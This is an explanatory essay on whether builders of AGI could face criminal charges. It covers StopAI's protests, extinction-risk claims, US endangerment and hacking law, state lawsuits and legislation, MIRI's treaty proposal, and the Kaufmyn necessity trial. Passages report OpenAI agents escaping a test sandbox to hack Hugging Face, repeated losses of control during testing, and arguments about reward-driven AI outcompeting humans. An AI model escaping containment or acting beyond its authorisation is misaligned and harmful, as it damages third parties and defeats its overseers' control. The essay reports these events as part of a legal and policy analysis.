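# Should builders of AGI be treated as criminals?

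## Who calls AI developers criminals, and on what grounds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to build one or the other. People in the field call them frontier developers because they train the most capable models. A few activists say these companies' leaders are committing a crime, because some of those leaders have said the technology could kill everyone.

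The fear of extinction starts with how developers make AI systems. A modern AI model learns from enormous amounts of data instead of being written line by line like ordinary software, and the result is billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, laid out the rest of the argument in August 2026 in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Companies train their models with rewards, and a system that pursues only its reward can become ruthless in getting it. Once an AI is as good at AI research as the best engineers, it could build a better AI, which could do the same in turn. Because software is easy to copy, people might soon face millions of systems that they cannot control and that outcompete them at business, science and war. Each step of this argument is open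 to dispute, and estimates of the danger differ enormously even among people who take it seriously.

### StopAI

StopAI (also written "Stop AI"), an activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area, makes the accusation most bluntly. Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, moved there from Seattle in 2024 to found it, according to the local public broadcaster KQED. Guido Reichstadter, who left two teenage children in Miami to join the cause, is also a co-founder. Sources differ on the other founders. A press release from StopAI (2025) adds Derek Allen, while *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, lists the organiser Remmelt Ellen. The best-known member is Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught at City College of San Francisco for some 40 years and whom a jury convicted in June 2026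 over a blockade of OpenAI's doors. Kirchner left in November 2025, after the group accused him of assaulting a fellow member.

Stop AI is a small group. About 20 members attended its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

In its written proposal, StopAI asks governments to ban AGI permanently, to disband companies that work only on general-purpose AI, to track computer hardware as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and to destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would first outlaw any neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then lower the limit to 10¹². A current graphics card performs that many operations in well under a second, so the rule as written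 would forbid nearly all neural networks, not just general-purpose ones. The proposal compares the lower limit with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, which confuses a total number of operations with a rate. StopAI would phase out older systems slowly to avoid a collapse of infrastructure, but adds that such a collapse is better than extinction. It also wants a new federal agency, staffed only by people who believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

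StopAI plans to pursue these goals through civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent lawbreaking that aims to change a law or policy, usually with acceptance of the penalty. Its proposal relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which StopAI takes to show that movements rarely fail once 3.5 percent of a population actively joins in peaceful protest. "We will never turn violent," the group writes, and it promises to condemn anyone who does. It admits that civil disobedience may not work.

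StopAI's proposal makes seven demands. It calls for shutting down the companies and eliminating the models, but not for prosecuting anyone. The language of crime appears instead in press releases, speeches outside courthouses, and social media posts.

### The accusation in four steps

Put in order, those statements amount to an argument:

1. The leaders of frontier developers say that their work could kill everyone.
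2. They impose this risk on all of humanity, which has not agreed to it.
3. They carry on for money, power or some other advantage.
4. Anyone else who knowingly put people in such danger would face prosecution.

Kirchner stated the first step through a bullhorn in February 2025, when he told a crowd that OpenAI was "trying to build something that they admit could kill us all". StopAI (2025) stated the second in an April 2025 press release, writing that "OpenAI is knowingly risking everyone's lives".

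In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post from October 2024, Ellen tried to support the point about consent with a 2023 poll in which 63 percent of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. He acknowledged that most Americans probably did not feel strongly about it yet, and that answering a poll takes little commitment. A more serious problem with the argument is that motorists and airlines also endanger people who never individually agreed to it, and hardly anyone considers them criminals for that. The activists' stronger argument is that AI companies are putting everyone at risk at once, and that they decided for themselves how much danger was acceptable.

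The third step seems the weakest. Speaking from jail in August 2026, Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! that technology executives know the risk and are "doing it anyway, because they don't care", and that they expect to have their minds uploaded and become immortal. StopAI claimed in an April 2025 press release that Altman would keep AGI's profits for himself. Neither claim comes with proof, and the argument doesn't need either. Someone acting out of misguided idealism would endanger others just as much, although motive affects how harshly we judge the person and perhaps whether we think the risk was worth taking.

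The fourth step appears to be a legal claim. Whether it holds depends on what existing offences cover and whether they can apply to a danger that is only forecast.

### What lab leaders have said about extinction

Step one has the best evidence of the four, though StopAI sometimes makes more of it than is there.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015, before the company existed, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A 2026 opinion piece in the Riverfront Times quoted the line. The quotation activists use most comes from a January 2023 interview, in which Altman described a best case for AI that was almost too good to imagine and said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Kaufmyn gave those words as one of her reasons for the blockade. They are real, and alarming from someone in his position, but they describe a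 worst case, and Altman did not say how likely it was.

StopAI's April 2025 press release also quotes Altman's prediction that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies created in the meantime. Altman made the remark at a technology event in 2015, but StopAI's reference leads to a survey of AI researchers, which is not a source for the quote.

The firmest document is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so it is hard for any of the three to claim that they thought the danger was imaginary. Protothema's *OpenAI CEO signs letter warning AI could cause Human “Extinction”* (2023) openly mocked Altman for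 signing, on the ground that he was probably doing more than anyone alive to bring advanced AI about.

Numerical estimates of the risk are scarcer, but in September 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. StopAI shared a news story's headline about this on the social network Bluesky. The story used the phrase to cover badly misused AI and threats to whole societies as well as existential risks, so 25 percent is not Amodei's estimate of the chance of extinction, although people often cite it as one.

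Higher or more specific figures come from people who do not run these companies. KQED reports that StopAI members often cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton for a 20 percent chance that AI could "wipe us out". The political scientist Holdo (2026) reports in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that in September 2026 an OpenAI employee whose job was to monitor AI agents suggested a 70 percent risk of extinction unless governments regulate seriously and the labs slow down together. StopAI's favourite figure, 19 percent, is the average answer from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. A minority of very high answers raised that average, and the median answers were 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording. The questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

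The leaders have conceded that extinction is a serious possibility, but apart from Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, none of these statements shows that they think it likely. This may be enough for the accusation, since a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone would be monstrous by any ordinary standard of safety. Some in StopAI believe the chance is much higher. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* praised the blockades but begged the group to stop tying itself to the claim that extinction is over 99 percent likely, because even natural allies would have to disown it. The case against the executives is stronger without that claim, because it then rests on their own estimates, which they can hardly call hysterical.

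In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman urged the public to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* called the violence terrifying and morally wrong, then asked who had inflamed the rhetoric in the first place.

### A legal charge or a moral one

"Criminal" can mean that someone has broken a particular law, or that what they are doing is an outrage. StopAI mixes the two meanings. The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Sam Altman Ambushed Onstage* reported that the group accused OpenAI in November 2025 of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". This accusation fails legally because attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and the allegation in the four steps is only that the executives know of a danger and continue anyway. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman is "consciously endangering the existence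 of humanity", which is closer to the criminal-law definition of recklessness, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Supporters outside StopAI have mostly kept to the moral sense of "criminal." David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. "These companies have put a gun to all of our heads," he said, and he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action. StopAI's press coordinator described Evitable as loosely affiliated with the group, so Krueger is not a complete outsider. His comparison captures the lack of consent very well but is weaker in other respects, because a gunman means to threaten, everybody agrees on what a gun does, and some people expect AI, unlike a gun, to cure diseases.

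Holdo quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calling it farcical that a 69-year-old woman goes to jail for a nonviolent protest while AI executives stay free, even though they say their future products may cause human extinction. His complaint is about proportion, and one could agree with it and still think that Kaufmyn broke the law and Altman has not.

Leahy's position is more careful than either. He wants governments to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", just as they forbid private companies to build a nuclear bomb. Asking for a new crime suggests that creating superintelligence is not already a crime under present law.

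Kaufmyn's conviction prompted the demand that AI developers actually be prosecuted. In June 2026 Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco District Attorney, welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". On her way to jail, Kaufmyn said she was "not the one that should be in jail" (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). In October 2026 campaigners answered Jenkins with her own charge of endangering the public, and called on her to "Prosecute the Real Criminals".

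The accusation was now directed at a district attorney, who could in principle act on it, but it also became harder to defend. A district attorney cannot ban a technology and can bring charges only for offences that legislators have already defined, so anyone making the accusation has to identify an existing crime that fits. Kaufmyn herself had been turning to legislators. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she said StopAI had begun to demonstrate outside City Hall because the legislators inside are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

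### What the developers answer

OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment before the trial, and Altman's attorney declined to comment. The developers' defence therefore has to come from their general arguments for their work.

Defenders of AI developers begin with the benefits. OpenAI says that it is developing AGI so that it "benefits all of humanity", and people across the industry hope it will cure cancer and help solve climate change. If even part of this is right, stopping would also lead to deaths from diseases that faster science would have cured. Leahy came to AI as a teenager with the same hope. These benefits matter to the charge of recklessness, which requires an *unjustifiable* risk, because a large enough benefit might justify considerable risk.

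StopAI replies that no experiment could ever prove that a system smarter than humanity will stay safe forever, so no benefit justifies building one. That standard is too strict, since no vaccine could meet it either. But a faulty vaccine would not kill everyone, and StopAI could drop the demand for proof and still object to a risk anywhere near Amodei's estimate.

Anthropic in particular has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. "Somebody else would have done it" is normally a poor excuse, but if a careful company lowers the total risk, it makes little sense to accuse that company of imposing it. Whether it does depends on how much each new competitor speeds up the others, which is very hard to measure, and every company in the race can tell itself that it is more careful than the rest.

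StopAI answers that the leading companies are all in the United States, so Americans should stop them first and then help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their own governments. It cites a 2023 poll in which 67 percent of Americans favoured limits on powerful models even at the risk of falling behind China. The proposal itself uses the word "faith", and it offers little more than that as a plan for China.

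Finally, the companies point to their safety work. They test models for dangerous abilities and publish risk assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty about how its models behave. Leahy dismisses all such ratings as marketing with no real scientific evidence behind them. That seems too quick, since a company that wanted only to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish a worse rating than before. A better argument for him is that, a few weeks before the new rating, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure environment and attacked another company with no human overseeing them.

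Safety work is an awkward defence against an accusation of recklessness. It is evidence that the companies take care, but every published assessment is also a dated record of what they knew about the danger when they decided to continue.

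## What criminal law could reach, now and under proposed laws

The existing crime closest to the accusation is reckless endangerment, which in many US states means recklessly putting others in danger of death or serious injury. Unlike manslaughter, which requires a death, it applies even if nobody is hurt, so in principle a prosecutor could act before any catastrophe.

### Reckless endangerment

Many states based their reckless endangerment laws on the Model Penal Code, a template published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 211.2 makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly adopted the same wording in *Recklessly endangering another person*. Under section 2.02, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable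 risk is reckless only if it grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation.

New York has two grades of reckless endangerment. The lower one applies to anyone who recklessly creates "a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20*). It carries less than a year in jail. The higher one is a felony with a maximum of seven years. It requires a grave risk of death and "a depraved indifference to human life" (FindLaw, *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*).

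California, where most of the leading labs are, has no general offence of this kind. Its penal code covers particular dangers, such as endangering a child or firing a gun with gross negligence. The San Francisco District Attorney, from whom campaigners demanded prosecutions in October 2026, therefore could not bring this charge. Her nearest general substitute would be public nuisance, which in California is a misdemeanour as well as a ground for civil suits, but it fits an existing harm, such as a factory's fumes, much better than a predicted one. A prosecutor in New York or Pennsylvania would first have to connect the conduct to that state.

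Suppose one could, and the developer had said in a public interview that the chance of a catastrophe that kills most people was 10 percent. Awareness is often the hardest element to prove because defendants deny having noticed the danger, but here the prosecutor could play the interview to the jury. However, the estimate covers the total danger from AI, so it is not quite an admission about the danger of one company's next model.

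A developer's own estimate of a 10 percent risk may not prove that the risk is substantial. The law sets no numerical threshold, and 10 percent is not trivial when Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a 17 percent risk. But the revolver's odds can be counted, while the developer's figure is a personal judgement that other experts put far higher or near zero. A prosecutor would have to show that training a particular model created a real danger when the company trained it, and the developer's belief that it did would not be enough. In 1978 a Pennsylvania appeals court held that pointing an unloaded BB gun at people was not reckless endangerment, because the defendant had no actual ability to hurt them that way. Real danger would be hard to show for a single model, because most of the feared harm would come from later systems and from decisions that nobody has made yet.

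Proving that the risk was unjustified would be harder still. Jurors would have to weigh the purpose of the work, including the hope of curing diseases, and then decide whether a law-abiding person in the developer's place would have stopped. No statute forbids the work, several large companies do it openly, and the federal government encourages it. American judges have long accepted in negligence cases that a whole industry can be careless, so following common practice doesn't prove that a developer acted reasonably. But it would be hard to prove a *gross* deviation from how a law-abiding person would act when the developer's competitors do the same work with official approval.

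The New York felony requires depraved indifference, so it almost certainly would not apply. The state's highest court found no depraved indifference in a man who had unprotected sex with his partner after learning that he was HIV-positive, according to New York Appellate Digest. A company that employs safety researchers and publishes risk assessments would have a better defence than he did. That leaves a misdemeanour, whose maximum sentence of less than a year in jail suggests that legislators never had in mind conduct that risks eight billion lives.

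Building a case on admissions also has a practical drawback. If executives' candid statements about risk became the main evidence against them, their lawyers would advise silence, and the public would learn less about the danger.

### Ten points of risk or one

Having many developers complicates the charge further. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent with every company at work, and would be 9 percent if one company withdrew and the others carried on. It is unclear whether that company has created ten percentage points of risk or one.

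One point better measures the difference the company makes, since the other nine would exist without it. But suppose there are five such companies. Their separate contributions add up to five points, while the total is ten, so half of the risk is assigned to nobody if we count only what each company could remove on its own. American courts have faced this problem in drag-racing cases. In some, they convicted both drivers when only one of the cars hit a bystander, reasoning that each driver had encouraged the other. AI companies in a race might be in a similar position, although they would answer that they are competing and never agreed to race.

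Adding one percentage point to the risk that everyone dies means 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. For each person, that added risk is roughly 80 times an American's yearly chance of dying on the road. But it would be hard to prove that a company added that point. If Anthropic is right about the value of careful developers, one such developer's withdrawal might raise the risk from 10 percent to 11, and no existing method could establish beyond reasonable doubt which figure is right.

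### The Hugging Face break-in

A charge over the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would avoid most of this, because the break-in has already happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. A person who knowingly did the same would have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, as the law firm Alston & Bird explained in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). That does not by itself show that OpenAI committed a felony.

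Intent is the obstacle to prosecution, because the act's main hacking offences punish someone who intentionally gains access to a computer without authorization. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent, and nobody there is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) made the best case for liability. They pointed to the act's clause on recklessly causing damage, which can be a felony when losses are large enough. They argued that testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to outside networks could be reckless. The weakness of this theory is that the clause still requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage.

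They also cited *United States v. Morris*, the 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him. Under that precedent, a program's autonomy alone is not a defence. The case is less useful on the question of intent, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and was mistaken only about how much harm it would do, whereas OpenAI says it meant its agents to stay inside.

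A prosecutor might get around this with wilful blindness, the doctrine that treats deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it. Alston & Bird thought that intent would be hard to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. The California Attorney General's later civil filing, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI removed protections for testing and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. A criminal case could depend on whether staff ignored the signs or missed them. Staff who saw the signs and chose not to look further might have been wilfully blind, whereas staff who overlooked them were at most negligent, which is not enough. On the public evidence, the claim that OpenAI committed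 a felony is unproven, and it will probably remain so unless internal messages show that someone expected a break-in and let the test run.

No court has decided how the act's intent rules apply to an autonomous agent. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya also sees a possible gap in the UK's computer misuse law. It asks whether recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should itself be an offence.

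Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it noticed the intrusion, Above the Law reported. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In June 2026, a month before the break-in, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to hack, but no prosecutor appears to have announced a criminal investigation of the break-in. Alabama's attorney general is investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice has also served OpenAI with a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

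### What California and Florida allege

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit names two OpenAI entities and no executives, and it asks for court orders and financial penalties. Its language comes close to accusing OpenAI of recklessness. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, falsely told the public that its testing was under strict control, and has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of an irreversible loss of control. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

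A smaller civil case is closer to criminal law because it relies on a statute in California's penal code. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit, alleges that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law and wants a court to forbid further unauthorized access. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group also relies on a California law that bars companies from arguing that their AI caused a harm on its own. That second law applies only to civil liability. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

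Florida is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, not over building AGI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the investigation in April 2026 after prosecutors read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. The theory is that OpenAI may have aided or abetted the crime. Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Bloomberg Law reported in *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) that OpenAI has denied responsibility for the shooting and says it is cooperating.

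In June Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against Altman as well as OpenAI. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, gross negligence and public nuisance, and they mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. In September he requested a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, which is close to what StopAI wants. The state's lawyers used Altman's public comments about slowing down against him. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes them as writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that it wanted rules for the entire industry, "not just one company".

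These cases suggest that civil courts are a more promising place to challenge developers than criminal courts. The standard of proof is lower, a judge can order a company to change what it does, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove what an engineer intended.

### From perjury to fines

Legislators have come close to criminal penalties for frontier developers once, in a bill that would have punished them for lying to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic abilities and certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury means wilfully making a material statement that one knows to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison. A developer who built a model with catastrophic abilities and described it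 truthfully would have committed no crime under this clause.

But opponents, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their software. Wiener replied in a July 2024 open letter that this was false, because an honest mistake is not perjury. He was right about the bill's text, but the critics had a better point about the atmosphere it would create, since engineers would have had to sign sworn statements about systems that nobody fully understands.

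In August 2024 an Assembly committee removed the perjury clause and left only civil enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Later laws have provided only for fines.

| Measure | Status | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before August 2024 | Amended | Up to four years in prison for knowingly false certification, plus civil penalties |
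| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed September 2024 | Civil penalties tied to the cost of training the model |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, with agreed amendments | Signed December 2025 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal) | Introduced September 2025 | At least $1 million a day for deploying a model outside a federal testing programme |

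SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what the earlier bill's perjury clause was for. A false statement that would have been a felony under that bill now carries a maximum fine of $1 million. SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest of them and far less for OpenAI.

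The federal bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is tougher because its fines grow daily. Hawley later opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. His bill would regulate advanced AI but would not make building it a crime. A few proposals have gone further. In a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI suggested that the government consider outlawing publication of the inner workings of powerful models, possibly with jail time.

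### Outlawing superintelligence by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to ban the development of superintelligence altogether. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers cannot choose what a trained system will ultimately pursue. They say a superintelligence with even slightly alien goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live, and humanity would get no second attempt. If they are right, a careful company is about as dangerous as a careless one, and a ban in a single country would only move the danger abroad. They therefore propose a worldwide ban that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

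In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement that puts this into treaty language. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The limit for the ban is roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate was used to train GPT-4. MIRI's draft would leave most ordinary machine learning alone, since its monitoring threshold is ten billion times higher than StopAI's eventual limit.

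Verification would depend on chips, which are easier to find than software. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a registered facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running continuously at their full theoretical speed would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a cheater with a small hidden cluster would make slow progress. Only a few companies can make such chips, which would help inspectors track new ones. Members would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, protect whistleblowers and share intelligence. Enforcement would start with diplomatic and economic pressure and could end with sabotage or military strikes on a secret project. Governments would use this force, and Yudkowsky rejects private violence.

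Such a treaty would eventually lead countries to make violations a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires its members to outlaw chemical weapons at home, and US law makes developing one a serious felony. But the US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, so a ban passed next year could not be used to punish today's developers for training a model this year. The ban would give everyone notice and bind competitors equally. It would also make prosecution easier than in an endangerment case. Because legislators would already have settled the argument about risk in public, prosecutors could prove that a company had exceeded the legal limit instead of having to persuade a jury that the chance of extinction was 10 percent and unjustifiable.

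One objection is that countries would cheat or never join. MIRI admits the political will does not yet exist, but argues that a rival government has no interest in building something that would kill its own people. This argument applies only to governments that accept MIRI's view of the danger. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence would have a strong reason to run a secret project, so the draft relies heavily on inspections.

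Better algorithms are probably a greater threat to the plan than bad faith. If researchers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the computing power, a limit of 10²⁴ operations becomes ten times weaker without anyone breaking it. MIRI proposes letting the coalition lower its thresholds and banning such research. But policing research is much harder than counting chips, and in the United States it would raise free-speech problems, even though secrecy laws for nuclear weapons design set a precedent.

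Critics also fear that enforcement could start the kind of war it is meant to prevent, since bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might kill millions of people over a disputed danger. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that credible threats rarely need carrying out, and that even a war would leave survivors. The second reply depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. Risking war is easy to defend if extinction is nearly certain, as they believe, but the case is much less clear if the chance is 10 percent, and the medical and scientific benefits that a long ban would delay then matter more too. A government with the lower estimate might reasonably prefer licensing, or a pause with an end date.

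## The OpenAI blockade trial and the necessity defence

San Francisco's district attorney has charged three members of StopAI who tried to shut down OpenAI. No prosecutor has charged an AI developer over the risk of extinction. The three welcomed the prospect of a trial because they wanted to plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law was justified as the only way to prevent a greater harm. A jury would then have to consider whether OpenAI was putting everyone in danger.

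### The blockades

StopAI members blocked the road outside OpenAI's office at 1515 Third Street on 12 September 2024. They blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on 24 September and 21 October. StopAI announced that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter would go on trial for these protests in January 2025, though it expected a postponement. The two men were still awaiting trial when they returned to OpenAI in February.

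On Saturday 22 February 2025, OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street was closed. Kirchner announced that the group was about to lock the doors and invited bystanders to join. Reichstadter claimed "the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action" against an imminent threat to their lives, KQED reported. He then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door, and he, Wynd Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of it.

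OpenAI called 911. Police told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and the blockade ended with the chain being cut and the protesters receiving citations. Because they could have continued their protest a few feet away, it is hard to describe the case as punishment for what they were saying.

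### People v. Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last charge sounds more violent than the protest was because that section of the penal code also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave.

She, Kirchner and Reichstadter were originally going to stand trial together. They readily admitted blocking the doors and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman while he was onstage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Altman's lawyers tried to have it quashed. Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December.

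Kaufmyn could cite Altman's public warnings about AI to explain what she believed, but hearsay rules would generally keep jurors from treating them as proof that the danger was real. On the stand, Altman might have had to say how large he thought the danger was. Before the trial, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her lawyers hoped to reissue the subpoena if the judge allowed the necessity defence, but no report of the trial mentions Altman testifying.

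Kaufmyn stood trial alone. Evangelista had issued a warrant for Kirchner after he missed a hearing in November, and by the time of the trial he had been missing for months. Reichstadter had gone back to OpenAI in December, apparently in breach of a court order, and was jailed without bond. He was free by the day the trial opened, when he spoke outside City Hall. No verdict or dismissal is known for either man.

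Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, but in June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. She told Gazetteer SF that the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues". That offence does not apply to constitutionally protected activity, which may explain the ruling. The dismissal rests on Mishaan's account, and Democracy Now! still listed interference with a business among the charges in August. The separate count of trespassing with intent to interfere would stand whether or not the judge dismissed the business-interference count.

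Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She was sentenced to 14 days and was due to serve seven, because each day in jail counted as two. She began serving the sentence on 14 August. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but there is no public sign of an appeal against the convictions.

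### Did the jury consider necessity?

It is unclear from public reports whether Begert let the jury consider the necessity defence. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if he allowed it and less if he did not, so the question was still open when the trial began. In August, *"First in the World"* (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. The jurors may have considered the defence and rejected it, but a journalist could have written the same if they had convicted her without being allowed to consider it.

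Russell's appearance is a better clue, because a judge who thought AI risk entirely irrelevant would probably not have let him testify. But it doesn't prove that the judge instructed the jury on necessity. In April 2026, in a case about chickens and ducks, a California appeal court had found another use for evidence about a protester's reasons.

### California's six requirements

California's standard jury instruction on necessity is known as CALCRIM 3403. As Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program's *DxE Amicus Brief* notes, it puts the burden of proof on the defendant, who has to show that all of the following are more likely true than not:

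1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed it too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

If she lacks substantial evidence for any one of these, the judge can refuse to put the defence to the jury. Kaufmyn could meet some of them easily. She seems sincere, and she did not help to build the technology she was protesting against. A chained exit might be dangerous in a fire, but that danger is small compared with human extinction. It was harder for her to show that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate alternative, and that chaining a door could prevent anything.

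The main recent authority on emergencies is *People v. Hsiung* (2026), which the Animal Legal & Historical Center has published in full. Wayne Hsiung co-founded an animal rights group whose members entered two poultry farms in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, and removed birds they thought were suffering. The trial judge refused to let him argue necessity. According to a transcript excerpt in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025), she saw "some inherent conflict with affirmatively organizing an event" to combat an immediate danger. The Court of Appeal agreed that Hsiung had shown no emergency, because the activists had taken legal advice, consulted a veterinarian and trained volunteers well in advance.

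StopAI's preparations were simpler, but bringing a steel chain and a large padlock to a closed office on a Saturday still took planning. Some of its members had also been blockading the same company since September. Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that there was a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". California courts require a threat in the immediate future, and that forecast leaves time to do something else.

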